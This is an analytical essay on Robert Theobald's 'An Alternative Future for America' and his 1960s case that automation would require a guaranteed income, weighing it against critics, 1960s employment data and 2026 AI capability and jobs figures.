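# Robert Theobald's An Alternative Future for America (1968) and planning for a post-industrial society

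## The book and the economic argument behind it, 1961–1967

*An Alternative Future for America* (1968) is a collection of essays and speeches by the economist Robert Theobald. The Swallow Press of Chicago published the 186-page book, then a second edition, *An Alternative Future for America II*, in 1970 and *An Alternative Future for America's Third Century* in 1976. For several years before the first edition, Theobald had argued in magazines, speeches and a memorandum to the president that computers would soon do most paid work. He believed the United States would then need a way other than wages to distribute what the machines produced.

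The first edition's library record has no table of contents. Stephen Silha, a journalist who read the book in 1970 and later became Theobald's friend, briefly described its message in The Christian Science Monitor's tribute *Robert Theobald* (2000). He remembered a warning that the country was heading for a police state, environmental breakdown and economic disparity unless it gave up exponential material growth as its main goal. Silha may have read the second edition. Theobald's reasoning about machines, jobs and incomes appears in his other publications. Because the book is a collection of his essays and speeches, it very probably repeats much of that reasoning, but this is a guess, and the figures and proposals come from the other publications.

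Theobald (1929–1999) spent his childhood in British India, where his father was in business, and moved to England at 16. He studied economics at Cambridge, lived in Paris for three years, and in the late 1950s went to Harvard for graduate school but dropped out. He then worked as a consulting economist and, according to Silha, deliberately stayed out of universities. Silha also says Theobald preferred to be called a "radical economist" rather than a "futurist".

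Theobald's book *The Challenge of Abundance* came out in 1961. The magazine *The Nation* devoted its entire May 11, 1963, issue to his nine-chapter essay, which became the book *Free Men and Free Markets*. According to the magazine's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, he argued that technology had made obsolete the textbook definition of economics as the distribution of scarce resources. The problem, he said, was now abundance, and without large changes its benefits would go to the rich. He expected unemployment to rise among unskilled workers, older workers, minorities and young people looking for a first job, and said "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would prevent it. He thought retraining, unemployment insurance and Social Security were too piecemeal to help.

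In March 1964 a version of the argument reached the White House in a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964). The memorandum described simultaneous upheavals in production, in weapons and in the demand for human rights, but most of it concerned production. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, a note published at the time, names three people who prepared the statement: Theobald, the science publisher Gerard Piel, and W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin, the student radicals Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, and the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who added that he agreed broadly "though not entirely so". An assistant counsel to the president replied on April 6, listing what the administration was already doing about poverty and promising "thoughtful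 consideration".

### Cybernation

Theobald's fullest statement of the economics in his own name is the essay *Cybernation and Human Rights*, which the magazine Liberation printed in August 1964 and Richard Kostelanetz reprinted in a 1968 anthology. Theobald (1964) begins by explaining why he avoids the word "automation". To him, it meant something like an engine plant, where a block of metal enters one end of a row of machines and comes out the other as a finished engine block without anyone touching it. Such machinery is fast, but it does only what its builders set it up to do, so it could displace only a limited number of people.

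Cybernation means linking automated machinery to a computer, which Theobald described as "effectively a machine which will make decisions", and letting the computer run the machinery. Because the computer makes decisions, a plant under its control can switch from one task to another and no longer needs people to provide that flexibility. A few operators at computers could run the whole system, and he noted that the newest machines could nearly repair themselves. He expected cybernation to overtake the human mind, at least in production, as the industrial revolution had overtaken human muscle.

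From there the argument runs in four steps.

1. Machine systems take over all repetitive production work, mental as well as physical, "in the relatively near future".
2. Because the machines need so little labor, output can grow almost without limit.
3. Most people get the money to buy that output from a job. As jobs disappear, so does the means of buying what the machines can make.
4. Income must therefore come from somewhere other than a job.

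Theobald reports that "some authorities" put the need for conventional labor at 10 percent of the labor force, or even 2 percent. He does not say who they were, how they arrived at these figures or when they expected them to come true, and the two figures differ by a factor of five. They show how large a change he had in mind but are very weak evidence for it. Critics attacked the job-loss forecast early on. The argument does not need such an extreme forecast, though, because its third step starts to apply as soon as a sizable minority cannot find work.

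### Abundance, and who could buy it

Theobald welcomed the end of toil, comparing it to "the lifting of the curse of Adam." He quoted U Thant, the United Nations secretary-general, who held that rich countries could now have whatever resources they decided to have. In his view, there was no longer any excuse for poverty in America. He used the term abundance for the claim that machines can produce enough for everyone, leaving distribution as the remaining economic problem.

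Theobald wrote that for eight years the United States had been able to produce some $60 billion more in goods and services than it did, and that its capacity was also growing by at least $30 billion a year. He expected the yearly addition to reach $40 billion before 1970, $50 billion in the first half of the 1970s, $60 billion well before 1980 and $150 billion by the end of the century, and he called these estimates conservative.

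Theobald's figures do not point to "effectively unlimited" output. American national output in 1964 was a little over $600 billion, so the idle capacity was roughly a tenth of it and the annual addition roughly a twentieth. Steady growth of a little under 5 percent a year would produce something close to his whole series of annual additions, from $30 billion in 1964 to $150 billion in 2000. That is fast growth, but the country grew at least as fast in the mid-1960s with ordinary jobs and wages. The figures do support a narrower point, that factories and workers stood idle while millions of people were poor.

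The memorandum's signatories estimated that national output had to rise by $30 billion a year to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. Spending therefore had to grow quickly to keep up with capacity. But people without work, the committee argued, had only relief payments to spend, which made them "minimum consumers". The goods they would have bought were not made, so other workers lost their jobs and cut their spending too. The committee concluded that the link between incomes and jobs had become "the main brake" on what a cybernated economy could produce.

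The committee believed that military and space budgets had hidden some of this. That spending absorbed a tenth of national output and directly supported six to eight million jobs, and at least as many more depended on it indirectly. Together these were roughly a fifth of all American jobs, and the government had begun to trim the programs that paid for them.

The obvious reply from an economist of the period was that the government could raise demand by cutting taxes or by building the schools, parks and clean water systems the country lacked, and that jobs would follow. The signatories agreed about the schools and the water, but answered that Congress kept blocking such measures on the old principles of scarcity, and that the industrial system had no adequate mechanism for turning the potential into purchases. A different Congress could have met the political objection. The second objection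 was the real point of disagreement, because it assumed that new spending would no longer create enough new jobs.

On that point Theobald went further than most of his co-signers. The memorandum proposed public works, housing and teacher training for a period of transition, along with new planning agencies. In a footnote, Theobald and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker, dissented from the transition program. They considered it better suited to the economy of scarcity that the country was leaving. They expected machines to fill any new conventional job openings, in which case a jobs program could only postpone the problem.

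### Counting the unemployed

The official unemployment rate had stayed around or above 5.5 percent through the early 1960s and had just fallen to 5.1 percent, but Theobald thought it missed more than half of the problem. The government counted people as unemployed only if they had recently looked for work, which left out everyone who had given up. It counted people with a few hours of work as employed, though nearly 4 percent of the labor force in 1962 wanted full-time jobs and could find only part-time ones. It also left out underemployed people in declining farm, mining and factory districts who would have moved if there had been work elsewhere. Adding these groups together, he estimated that about eight million people were looking for jobs, compared with the official 3.6 million.

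What would that do to the unemployment rate? Theobald quotes the secretary of labor, Willard Wirtz, on an economy of 69 million jobs. The labor force is the people with jobs plus the people looking for them, so the official rate works out as

3.6 ÷ (69 + 3.6) = 5.0 percent,

which fits the published figure. If all eight million had no job at all, the rate would be

8 ÷ (69 + 8) = 10.4 percent.

This second figure is too high, because many of the eight million had jobs, though poor ones, and the 69 million already includes them. His part-time figure, 4 percent of a labor force of about 73 million, gives a rough correction of 2.9 million people. Subtracting them from the eight million leaves about 5.1 million with no work, a rate near 7 percent. Excluding the underemployed farmers and miners would lower the rate a little more, but he gave no number for them. His evidence therefore suggests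 a serious problem, with joblessness perhaps two-fifths above the official rate, well short of double, and roughly three million more people stuck in inadequate work.

The memorandum gives a stronger version of the same estimate, with more than eight million people "not working" who would like jobs, compared with an official figure of four million. It does not independently confirm the estimate, because Theobald contributed to both the memorandum and the essay, and whole passages match almost word for word.

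Theobald's argument was stronger for people who had stopped looking for work. An older worker who called himself retired could not take a job without affecting his Social Security. A worker in his prime often had to change his circumstances so much to qualify for relief that he could not easily change them back. Teenagers had the poorest job prospects, with unemployment in 1963 at 17 percent overall and 27 percent among Black teenagers. When such people gave up looking, the unemployment rate fell. Theobald attributed most of its recent fall to discouragement, citing the shrinking share of Americans who said they were in the labor force.

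His evidence for a "permanently depressed class" is mixed. He counted 38 million people in chronic poverty, close to a fifth of the population. But to show the trend, he used the poorest fifth's share of national income, which was 4.9 percent in 1944 and 4.7 percent in 1963. That share had not risen during two decades of growth, but it had barely fallen.

### An income as a constitutional right

Theobald's remedy was a guaranteed income that everyone could claim as a right, with or without work. In the 1964 essay he asked for "an absolute constitutional right" to enough money to live with dignity, and specified that no government agency, court or other organization could suspend or limit the payments. He had two reasons for making the right so strict. He thought many existing jobs were already make-work, so it made no sense for a person's living to depend on finding one. He also argued that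 most people might one day live on public payments, and that an official who could stop the payments would then have power over nearly everybody. A right that no one could suspend would also protect dissenters, who always suffer for disagreeing with their neighbors.

Theobald called the guaranteed income a prerequisite for solving the country's real problems, starting with education, where he proposed paying students a salary. The same essay calls for medical care regardless of income and for three new consumer and civic rights: guarantees of the quality of goods, the right to buy from any seller, and information free of deliberate distortion for private gain. In June 1964 he made the case for a guaranteed income in *The Cybernated Era* (Theobald, 1964), a speech on "income provisions" to the International Association of Personnel in Employment Security, whose members ran the country's employment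 offices.

Peel (1967) describes Theobald's plan in *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals*, a Library of Congress survey for Congress. Theobald called the plan Basic Economic Security and meant it for every citizen and for anyone who had lived in the country for five years. He first set the guarantee at $1,000 a year for each adult and $600 for each child, then raised it to $1,050 and $650, with later increases of at least 5 percent a year. He regarded these amounts as bare subsistence. The government would pay the full difference between a family's own income and its guarantee, plus a premium of 10 percent of the family's income from work and assets.

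Peel works the case of a couple with two children. Their guarantee is $3,400. If they have $2,000 of their own, the government pays $1,400 to bring them up to the guarantee and $200 as the premium, and they end the year with $3,600. Put generally, a family with a guarantee of G and a private income of y, where y is less than G, receives

y + (G − y) + 0.1y = G + 0.1y.

The guarantee covers everyone, but only families below the line receive payments. A poor family would gain little by working, since it keeps ten cents of each dollar it earns. Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, had proposed a negative income tax, which pays people below a set income a fraction of what they lack. Under his illustrative version, the same family would have had a total income of $1,500 if it earned nothing and $2,500 if it earned $2,000. This was much less generous, but it let the family keep half of what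 it earned.

The difference comes from what each man expected to happen to jobs. Friedman wanted to help a poor minority without discouraging them from working, and hoped eventually to replace most welfare programs with a single payment. Theobald also expected his plan to gradually replace Social Security, unemployment compensation and public assistance. But he saw little value in a strong incentive to look for jobs he expected to vanish soon, and offered the ten-cent premium mainly for fairness and to make the plan easier to accept. He later conceded that some negative income tax plans did this less clumsily. If jobs did not vanish, the small premium would become a serious defect, so the plan's design depends on his forecast, although the moral case for a minimum income does not.

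By the mid-1960s there was a body of writing on the guaranteed income. Theobald edited *The Guaranteed Income*, a symposium published by Doubleday, to "break the link between jobs and income". Kirkus Reviews described the book as mostly favorable to the idea. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm thought a guaranteed income could liberate human effort, but at least one contributor, William Vogt, feared it would add to the population explosion.

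The economist Robert Heilbroner mocked the proposal as a "Magic Rejuvenation Pill" in 1963 but then signed the Triple Revolution memorandum. In March 1966 he wrote that he would not object to a guaranteed income in the long run, but that the long run was still a long way off. Theobald (1966) answered in a letter to the New York Review of Books, accusing him of trying to side with both those who wanted to prepare and those who wanted to wait. Theobald also predicted that by the time the small children then in Head Start, the new federal preschool program, went to college, the world would have changed enough to startle even the radicals of 1966. This implied a date of around 1980, when those children turned 18.

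## The case against a society organized around jobs

In the fall of 1967 Theobald argued in a lecture at the University of Oklahoma that a job-centered society would not fix itself. In such a society a job is the main source of income, status and purpose, and schools prepare people for jobs. The university's alumni publication, *Sooner Magazine*, printed the lecture in January 1968 as *Robert Theobald Speaks on Student Power*. The printed text doesn't give the date of the lecture, but Theobald mentions a recent decision by Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to build a limited missile defense. McNamara announced it in September 1967, so Theobald must have spoken in the last months of that year. The lecture is from the right period for *An Alternative Future for America*, but no source shows that he included it in the book.

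The lecture describes three "traps" in which people follow a rule that makes sense for each of them but together produce a result that hardly anyone wants. Following the rule more skillfully does not help. Theobald thought the only way out was a "conceptual leap", by which he meant dropping the rule. He called all three traps immediate, meaning within the next twelve months, not the next twenty years.

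The war trap is the simplest. A country must be able to defend itself against any possible attack, so it and its rival must both install every weapon they can invent. McNamara had argued against missile defense while announcing a "thin" version of it, and Theobald was sure a massive version would soon follow. He compared the way out to the end of dueling, when people stopped using violence to settle disputes over personal honor. But dueling ended in countries that had courts and police, and two nuclear powers have no similar authority over them. His prediction also failed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses, which they reached through ordinary bargaining rather than a leap to a new way of settling disputes.

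### The job trap

The job trap starts with most people needing a job to survive. Students therefore want whatever employers want, and universities organize themselves to supply it. When a machine takes over a job, the worker has to train for another one. Walter Heller, who had recently chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, called this "retreading" people, and Theobald remarked that Heller had not noticed the word's effect on human dignity. Some people will not find work even after retraining, and if income still depends on a job, the government has to offer them one. This policy of making government the employer of last resort was popular in Washington at the time.

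Theobald expected these jobs to go to a few million people who lacked education, skills or the qualities that keep a person in a job, with federal bureaucrats in charge of them. He thought the officials would add rules until the system became what he called "slavery". They would begin with a rule that anyone 15 minutes late lost the day's pay. Then, because so many people disliked their work and kept asking for different jobs, the officials would forbid anyone to change jobs more than once every six months.

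The comparison to slavery goes too far, because workers in a government program can leave for any private employer who will hire them. The Works Progress Administration, the main jobs program of the New Deal, employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in 1938, roughly the size of Theobald's imagined program. It had many rules, but its workers left for private jobs as the economy recovered. Theobald would have answered that cybernation was about to eliminate those private jobs. If it did, the freedom to leave would be of little use, and officials would have the power he feared. His warning therefore depends on his job forecast. It also applies only to a government job offered in place of a guaranteed income. People who already had that income could refuse a public job they disliked, so officials would not have that power over them.

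As an alternative to a society organized around jobs, Theobald proposed that everyone receive resources as a right and decide what to do for themselves and for society. He named two policies that would follow in the long run: the guaranteed income and committed spending, a plan to maintain the incomes of middle-income people who lost their jobs.

Theobald gave committed spending one sentence in the lecture, without an amount, a time limit or a source of money. He had good reason to want it, because his guaranteed income came to $3,400 a year for a couple with two children, when a typical American family had about $8,000. An engineer with a mortgage who lost his job to a computer would have been ruined on $3,400, and middle-class voters would have had little reason to support the change. But committed spending would also pay more to people who had earned more, even though the machines had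 made all their jobs equally unnecessary. That is hard to reconcile with an equal right to the output of machines, especially as Theobald told the students that abundance was a gift from earlier generations that nobody living could claim credit for.

### Maslow against Skinner

Theobald thought that whether people would do anything useful with an income but no job depended on which of two psychologists was right, B. F. Skinner or Abraham Maslow. Skinner studied how rewards and punishments shape behavior, and Theobald summarized his view as saying that people do not move unless something pushes them. Maslow thought that people turn to higher goals once they have met their basic needs, which Theobald shortened to saying that people rise to challenge.

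Theobald said that nobody could accept both Skinner and Maslow. Anyone who agreed with Skinner had to make life on welfare as unpleasant as possible, so that people would try to get off it. But if Maslow was right, poverty itself prevented poor people from helping themselves, and harsh welfare rules made the problem worse.

This is the weakest part of the lecture. Skinner thought punishment worked badly and preferred rewards, so a follower of his would be more likely to let poor people keep most of what they earned than to make welfare miserable. Maslow's theory does not imply that people who feel secure will choose work that others value. Most importantly, the choice is not only between Skinner and Maslow, because a person can need security and also respond to pay. It is more useful to ask how much less people work when they have a guaranteed income, which the federal government began testing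 in 1968 with the first of several negative income tax experiments. People worked somewhat less on average. Wives and young people cut back more than husbands, few of whom stopped working. Theobald's own plan also combined security with a reward for work, since it let a poor family keep ten cents of each dollar it earned.

### The consumption trap

The third trap follows from the second. If everyone must have a job, somebody has to buy everything the workers can make. Theobald predicted a reversal of status in which the most privileged people would be allowed to consume very little, while a "peon" would have to consume an enormous amount every year.

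Theobald gave two examples. The Department of Agriculture had decided to produce a film on the joys of smoking, for export only. He also thought television taught children under five to buy frantically and stay in debt. When he made this second point on television, another panelist assured him that children knew by the age of ten that the advertisements were false. Theobald replied that this might explain why young people had so little respect for adults.

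Theobald thought that to escape a society organized around jobs, Americans would have to give up the belief that "enough" is a thousand dollars more than they have. He expected them to do so because people were already taking in more sensations than they could enjoy and the country would run out of places to put its garbage. These are reasons for some people to buy less, but they do not show that a whole economy will stop growing.

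The trap also complicates Theobald's earlier economics. In 1964 he had complained that Americans could not buy all that their factories could make, and now he complained that they had to. The two positions are compatible if poor people need to buy more and most others already have enough. The 1964 essay hinted at this when it called for longer-lasting products because survival would eventually require the greatest possible economy in raw materials. But then income has to move from people with plenty to people with little, which is much harder politically than just giving the poor a claim on idle factories.

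### Abundance and the cost of machines

Robert L. Cunningham, a philosopher at the University of San Francisco, disputed the premise that scarcity was ending in a critique of the Triple Revolution memorandum, published in the conservative journal Modern Age in about 1965. In economics, a good is scarce if getting more of it means giving up something else. Cunningham wrote that if average family income rose from $7,000 to $50,000, people would still want more than they had and would still have to choose, so economics would be as useful as before. He also rejected the reply that machines would satisfy everyone's needs, though not all their wants. The word "need" is less definite than it sounds, he argued, because people say they need a new rug or more highways, and only an authority could draw the line for everyone.

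Theobald's argument holds up against part of this criticism. He used "abundance" to mean enough for everyone, and a society can agree on a minimum income without satisfying every whim. Cunningham anticipated this reply and said that none of the predicted effects of automation would follow from abundance in that sense. He had a point about jobs, because if people still want things, there is still work that someone might pay for.

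He illustrated this with 50 million robots that march out of the earth and work for an occasional squirt of oil. A $2,000 car might then cost $1,000. Everyone would gain from lower prices, and displaced workers would face a "monstrous task of job reallocation", but not permanent unemployment. The argument assumes that people want some things the robots cannot fully supply. People can nearly always find work at a low enough wage, but the argument does not show that they could live on it. Cunningham also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that anyone competing with an automatic machine must accept the economic conditions of slave labor.

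Cunningham's point about cost was more damaging in the short run. Real machines are not free. He cited an estimate by the economist Yale Brozen that automating American manufacturing as fully as possible would cost $2.5 trillion, when manufacturers spent about $15 billion a year on plant and equipment. At that rate it would take

2,500 ÷ 15 ≈ 167 years,

even if none of the money went to expansion. Brozen said two centuries. The estimate uses the prices of the early 1960s, and computers were getting cheaper very quickly, so it says little about the year 2000. It does show why Theobald's "relatively near future" was too soon.

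The memorandum had also called for a new definition of work. Cunningham thought this was an attempt to keep the praise attached to the word while dropping the requirement to make something others would pay for. Theobald did this when he described students as "working" and proposed to pay them. But a guaranteed income does not depend on redefining work, and Cunningham rather liked Milton Friedman's version of it. He calculated that the $45 billion spent on direct welfare programs in 1963 would have given $7,800 to each household in the poorest tenth. He objected to calling such payments a right, because he considered them charity, and to presenting them as a cure for mass unemployment that did not exist.

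### Objections from the left

In *The New Radicalism*, an essay in Partisan Review, the economist Stephen Rousseas (1965) agreed with Cunningham about jobs but not about government. He argued that growth and employment were not necessarily connected, and that public policy could achieve full employment at any growth rate. Technological change would then be a benefit. If the government failed to act, the failure was political and had nothing to do with abundance. He found it strange that the journalist Nat Hentoff had presented Theobald as a radical, since Theobald wanted to leave the market alone and hand out money. Rousseas called Theobald an economic conservative.

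He also expected the plan to cause inflation. Once everyone who wanted a job had one, the guaranteed income would increase spending faster than output could rise, particularly because the economy was shifting toward services, which were harder to automate. Prices would rise, the poor would fall below the minimum again, and the government would have to raise both their payments and those of the middle class. The severity of this problem depends on how the government funds the payments. Taxes would mostly move spending from some people to others, while borrowing or creating money would add to total spending. Idle factories would also absorb some of the new demand, although the large amount of idle capacity Theobald could point to in 1964 had shrunk considerably by 1968.

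Hentoff (1965), also in *Partisan Review*, thought that with American values as they were, a guaranteed income might lead to a bland, technically managed society, so education had to change as well. Bayard Rustin had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, but in *The New Radicalism* (1965) he warned that without a revolution Theobald's idea could become "a device whereby the haves buy off the have-nots". People with no part in production could not threaten to strike, so they would depend on the goodwill of those who paid them. Theobald's answer was to make the income a constitutional right, but such a right also needs people with the power to enforce it.

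Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964), by George and Louise Crowley, made the most radical version of this objection. The Crowleys accepted the diagnosis and agreed that people needed income, not jobs. They thought capitalism could survive paying everyone an income but could not resolve the conflict between an economy that sells to wage earners and machines that eliminate wages. They expected its planning agencies to serve the owners, who might end poverty simply to keep the population quiet. They placed their hopes in the permanently unemployed, whom they expected to become a revolutionary class.

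### The employment record, 1964–1969

Congress cut taxes in February 1964 to stimulate the economy, and the Crowleys said that about 70 percent of the gain had gone into automation equipment. Automated plants made that equipment, so the Crowleys expected little of the money to reach workers. Theobald, just as pessimistic, wrote in 1964 that a large proportion of Americans born in the 1950s and 1960s had no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job.

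The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes annual averages for the years that followed. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| Year | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Share of people with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 5.2% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 58.9% | 56.2% |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 59.2% | 56.9% |
| 1967 | 3.8% | 59.6% | 57.3% |
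| 1968 | 3.6% | 59.6% | 57.5% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 60.1% | 58.0% |

Theobald regularly answered good unemployment figures by saying that they left out people who had stopped looking for work. This was a fair objection in 1964, because labor force participation had fallen since the mid-1950s. If discouragement had also caused the later drop in unemployment, participation would have kept falling. Instead it rose, and the number of civilians with jobs grew from 69.3 million to 77.9 million. The objection is slightly stronger for men, whose participation fell from 81.0 to 79.8 percent while women's rose from 38.7 to 42.7 percent, but longer schooling and earlier retirement explain at least some of the men's decline.

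How much of this was the Vietnam War? William D. Phelan Jr., writing in the March 1969 magazine of the Ripon Society (1969), a group of young Republicans, argued that the war was hiding the effects of automation. He counted 700,000 more people in the armed forces, perhaps 1.1 million more defense-related jobs, and up to 1.5 million others that depended on the extra spending. Suppose that without the war all 3.3 million had been unemployed. With 2.8 million people already out of work in a civilian labor force of 80.7 million, the rate in 1969 would have been

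(2.8 + 3.3) ÷ (80.7 + 0.7) = 7.5 percent.

That is worse than in 1964, so the war could in principle account for the whole fall in unemployment. But this is an extreme case, because it uses Phelan's upper limits and assumes the government would have done nothing else with the money or the taxes. Even then, about six million of the 8.6 million new civilian jobs would remain. Unemployment also fell substantially in 1965, before most of the military buildup, which suggests the tax cut worked.

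The war boom supports Rousseas on the economics. Theobald had expected machines to fill any new openings, but when the government spent heavily on weapons and soldiers, employers hired people. The episode is less encouraging politically, since Congress had not been willing to spend that heavily on schools and housing.

By 1969 there was a serious shortage of skilled labor alongside high unemployment in the slums, according to William J. Kilberg in the same issue of the Ripon Society's magazine. The editors contrasted this with Theobald's prediction that people might one day pay for the privilege of working. Kilberg blamed a mismatch between people's skills and those employers wanted, and proposed paying companies to train the unemployed. He also reported that living costs had risen 4.7 percent in a year, so further spending would mostly have raised prices.

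Some of Kilberg's evidence supports Theobald. Unemployment among Black teenagers averaged 25 percent in 1968, compared with 27 percent in 1963, so five years of boom had hardly helped them. Kilberg agreed that the official figures missed people who had given up looking for work. He also quoted a headline about 20,000 unfilled jobs and 135,000 unemployed people in New York. Filling all those jobs with unemployed New Yorkers would still have left 115,000 without work, so skills were only part of the problem there.

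Theobald was right that prosperity could pass some groups by, but he overestimated how many. In 1999, when Americans born in the 1950s and 1960s were in their thirties and forties, about four in five people of prime working age had a job. The forecaster Herman Kahn, whom Phelan quotes, gave one reason in 1967 when he said the country still had almost no cybernated factories. Phelan thought this only meant the effects would come later, because inventions get publicity years before most businesses use them.

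### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

The guaranteed income came closest to becoming law after the forecast behind it had started to fail. In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have paid $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. The family could keep its first $720 of earnings without losing any benefit, and would then lose 50 cents for each further dollar. With $2,000 in earnings it would have received

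1,600 − 0.5 × (2,000 − 720) = $960,

for a total of $2,960. Theobald's plan would have given the same family $3,600. Nixon's also covered only families with children, and most adults who could work had to register for a job or training or lose their share of the payment. It was much closer to Friedman's proposal than to an income that no official could suspend.

The House of Representatives passed the plan in 1970 and a revised version in 1971, but the Senate never did. Some senators thought it too generous and others thought it not generous enough. In 1972 Congress dropped it and created Supplemental Security Income, a federal minimum income for elderly, blind or disabled people. This was a kind of guaranteed income, but only for groups whom few people expected to work.

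### The forecast in 2026

Machines have recently come much closer to doing the work Theobald had in mind. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Employment has not fallen to match. Unemployment that month was 4.0 percent, and according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), 59.3 percent of people had a job, a slightly larger share than in 1969. Theobald's old reply does apply to the latest change. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, unemployment fell only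 because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. But they need not have left because of AI. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), points to near-zero net immigration, and the population is also aging. Even when a machine can do freelance projects, employers may take years to reorganize around it, or may find other work for people.

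## Education, decision-making and planning

Theobald thought universities were training students for work that computers were about to take over. In the Oklahoma lecture, he said that they produced "surrogate computers", people who could carry through structured reasoning, which was also how he defined what a computer does. He called the university a "sausage machine" for turning out people who could hold jobs, which was his job trap as it applied to colleges.

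Theobald argued that examinations discouraged students from thinking. Employers wanted people with good grades, he said, and students earned them by answering multiple-choice questions, which meant sorting facts into fixed categories. Thinking made the facts harder to sort. A student who took on a serious subject would probably still be confused at the end of the semester and would fail the exam. The university would then expel him, and he would go to Vietnam. Theobald said that in his more cynical moments he wondered whether somebody had planned this to protect the status quo.

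The charge is exaggerated. Students also wrote essays, ran experiments and argued in seminars, none of which a computer of 1967 could do, and Theobald gave no evidence about how much of a degree consisted of multiple-choice tests. Structured reasoning is also worth learning even if a machine does it faster. Someone who cannot follow a calculation will struggle to tell when its premises are wrong, and Theobald wanted students to have that ability most of all.

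Alvin Toffler made a related charge against schools in his 1970 bestseller, describing their graduates as "tooled for survival in a system that will be dead before they are" (quoted in Slaughter, 2001). Like Theobald, he assumed that the jobs schools prepared people for would disappear within a working lifetime.

### Levels of learning

To explain what was missing, Theobald borrowed a theory from Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who studied learning and communication. He described three levels:

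1. A person learns a fact, such as that somebody has come in the door.
2. A person connects two facts. When the bell rings, it is time for lunch.
3. A person gets better at acting within a fixed situation. Going to lunch half an hour before the bell means a long line but plenty of food, while going half an hour after it means no line and no food.

Theobald used the example of choosing when to eat lunch. He said that education taught people only to pick the best time, when they also needed to discover the situation they were in, perhaps by asking why everyone eats at the same bell or why the kitchen runs out. He thought such questions were hard to ask because people do not notice their surroundings, just as a fish does not notice water. Expectations also tend to confirm themselves. Theobald thought people could discover their own picture of reality only by comparing it with someone else's.

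This is why he thought nobody could escape the war trap or the job trap just by getting better at following its rule.

Bateson himself was less hopeful about changing people's basic assumptions. He thought people learned early in life, mostly without noticing, what kinds of situations to expect, and then behaved in ways that confirmed the expectation. He thought these habits were difficult to change and rarely did, and he associated such change with psychotherapy and religious conversion. Theobald wanted colleges to change them in large numbers of students. A more modest version of his goal is realistic. A student who learns in a history course that most societies did not organize life around paid jobs has already compared one reality with another.

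### Fewer courses, more control and a student salary

Theobald's most practical reform was to cut the standard load from five courses a semester to three. He argued that creativity happens when the brain is playing and facts can combine at random, and that students had almost no time for this. He had been more hopeful about the change a year earlier. He did not discuss what students would give up by taking fewer courses, or whether they would spend the extra time thinking.

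Theobald also wanted students to control their own lives, which was what he meant by "student power". Most activists meant a student union strong enough to bargain with the faculty and administration as an equal. Theobald expected this to fail because the faculty and administration would still have the power. His own version had the same problem, since only the faculty could reduce the course load, and students who did not bargain would have to persuade them. He also did not say who would set standards, though a student who can choose what to study may not be the best judge of whether he is ready to design a bridge.

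Theobald went further in the 1964 essay, proposing a salary for everyone attending school or university, starting "possibly at 14" and rising with age. The payment would show that society valued the student, and by accepting it the student would recognize an obligation to society. The Department of Labor expected as many as 30 percent of students to drop out of high school that decade, and a salary would have helped those who left because they needed money.

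A salary for students fits oddly with the guaranteed income. Theobald did not want any official to be able to stop a person's basic payments, but a student would have to stay enrolled to collect the salary, so a principal who expelled him would also cut off his pay. A salary that rises with each further year of school also rewards approved behavior, much like the incentives Theobald later rejected when he chose Maslow over Skinner. He could have avoided both problems by paying teenagers the same amount in or out of school, but the payment would then no longer have been a salary for studying.

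### The road through the redwoods

Theobald admired what computers could do, and cited Herman Kahn's estimate that their capacity would grow between a billionfold and a trillionfold by the end of the century. But he compared the computer to an "idiot-savant", someone who calculates brilliantly without knowing what the calculations mean. He warned that a stupid question would get a stupid answer, and that people had never been good at recognizing either. The danger grew when people treated the computer as a god, because its authority made it hard for outsiders to challenge the values its operators had put into it.

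Theobald asked why roads in California always went through redwood forests. Planners used a computer to design the best road and defined "best" as cheapest. They entered a low value for the redwood groves because nobody had built anything on the land. They then added data on the other areas, and the computer calculated that the best route went through the trees.

Some invented figures show where the decision happens. Suppose the road through the groves costs $20 million to build, and the road around them costs $24 million plus $3 million for farmland. If the planners enter the groves at $1 million, the totals are

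20 + 1 = $21 million through the groves

24 + 3 = $27 million around them.

The computer correctly picks the cheaper route. It would pick the other one only if somebody entered a value of more than $7 million for the groves. The choice therefore depends on whether the groves are worth more than that, and the planners have answered this question, perhaps without noticing, before the computer starts.

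An engineer with a pencil could make the same mistake, so the example applies to cost calculations in general. Using a computer makes it worse because the assumption is harder to notice among thousands of others. Publishing the inputs and running the program again with different values would help a lot, though people would still disagree about what a redwood grove is worth. In the 1960s, campaigners fought a real plan of this kind, for a freeway through Prairie Creek Redwoods State Park, and the state eventually built a bypass instead.

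Theobald suspected a similar hidden assumption in the Vietnam War. He thought the military's war games might assume that people give up if an enemy bombs them enough, though he admitted that this was speculation. As a Briton, he doubted that assumption.

### Four conditions for a working society

Cybernetics is the study of how systems control themselves by responding to information about their own results. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heat on or off. Theobald claimed that cybernetics had identified four qualities that any functioning society needs.

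Theobald began with the need for accurate information, without which nobody can make intelligent decisions. This follows from cybernetics, since a thermostat with a broken thermometer can overheat the house. He thought American society had approved more dishonesty than any other society in history, under the names "management of the news" in government and "public relations" in business and universities. That is a moral and historical judgment, and he offered no comparison with other societies to support it.

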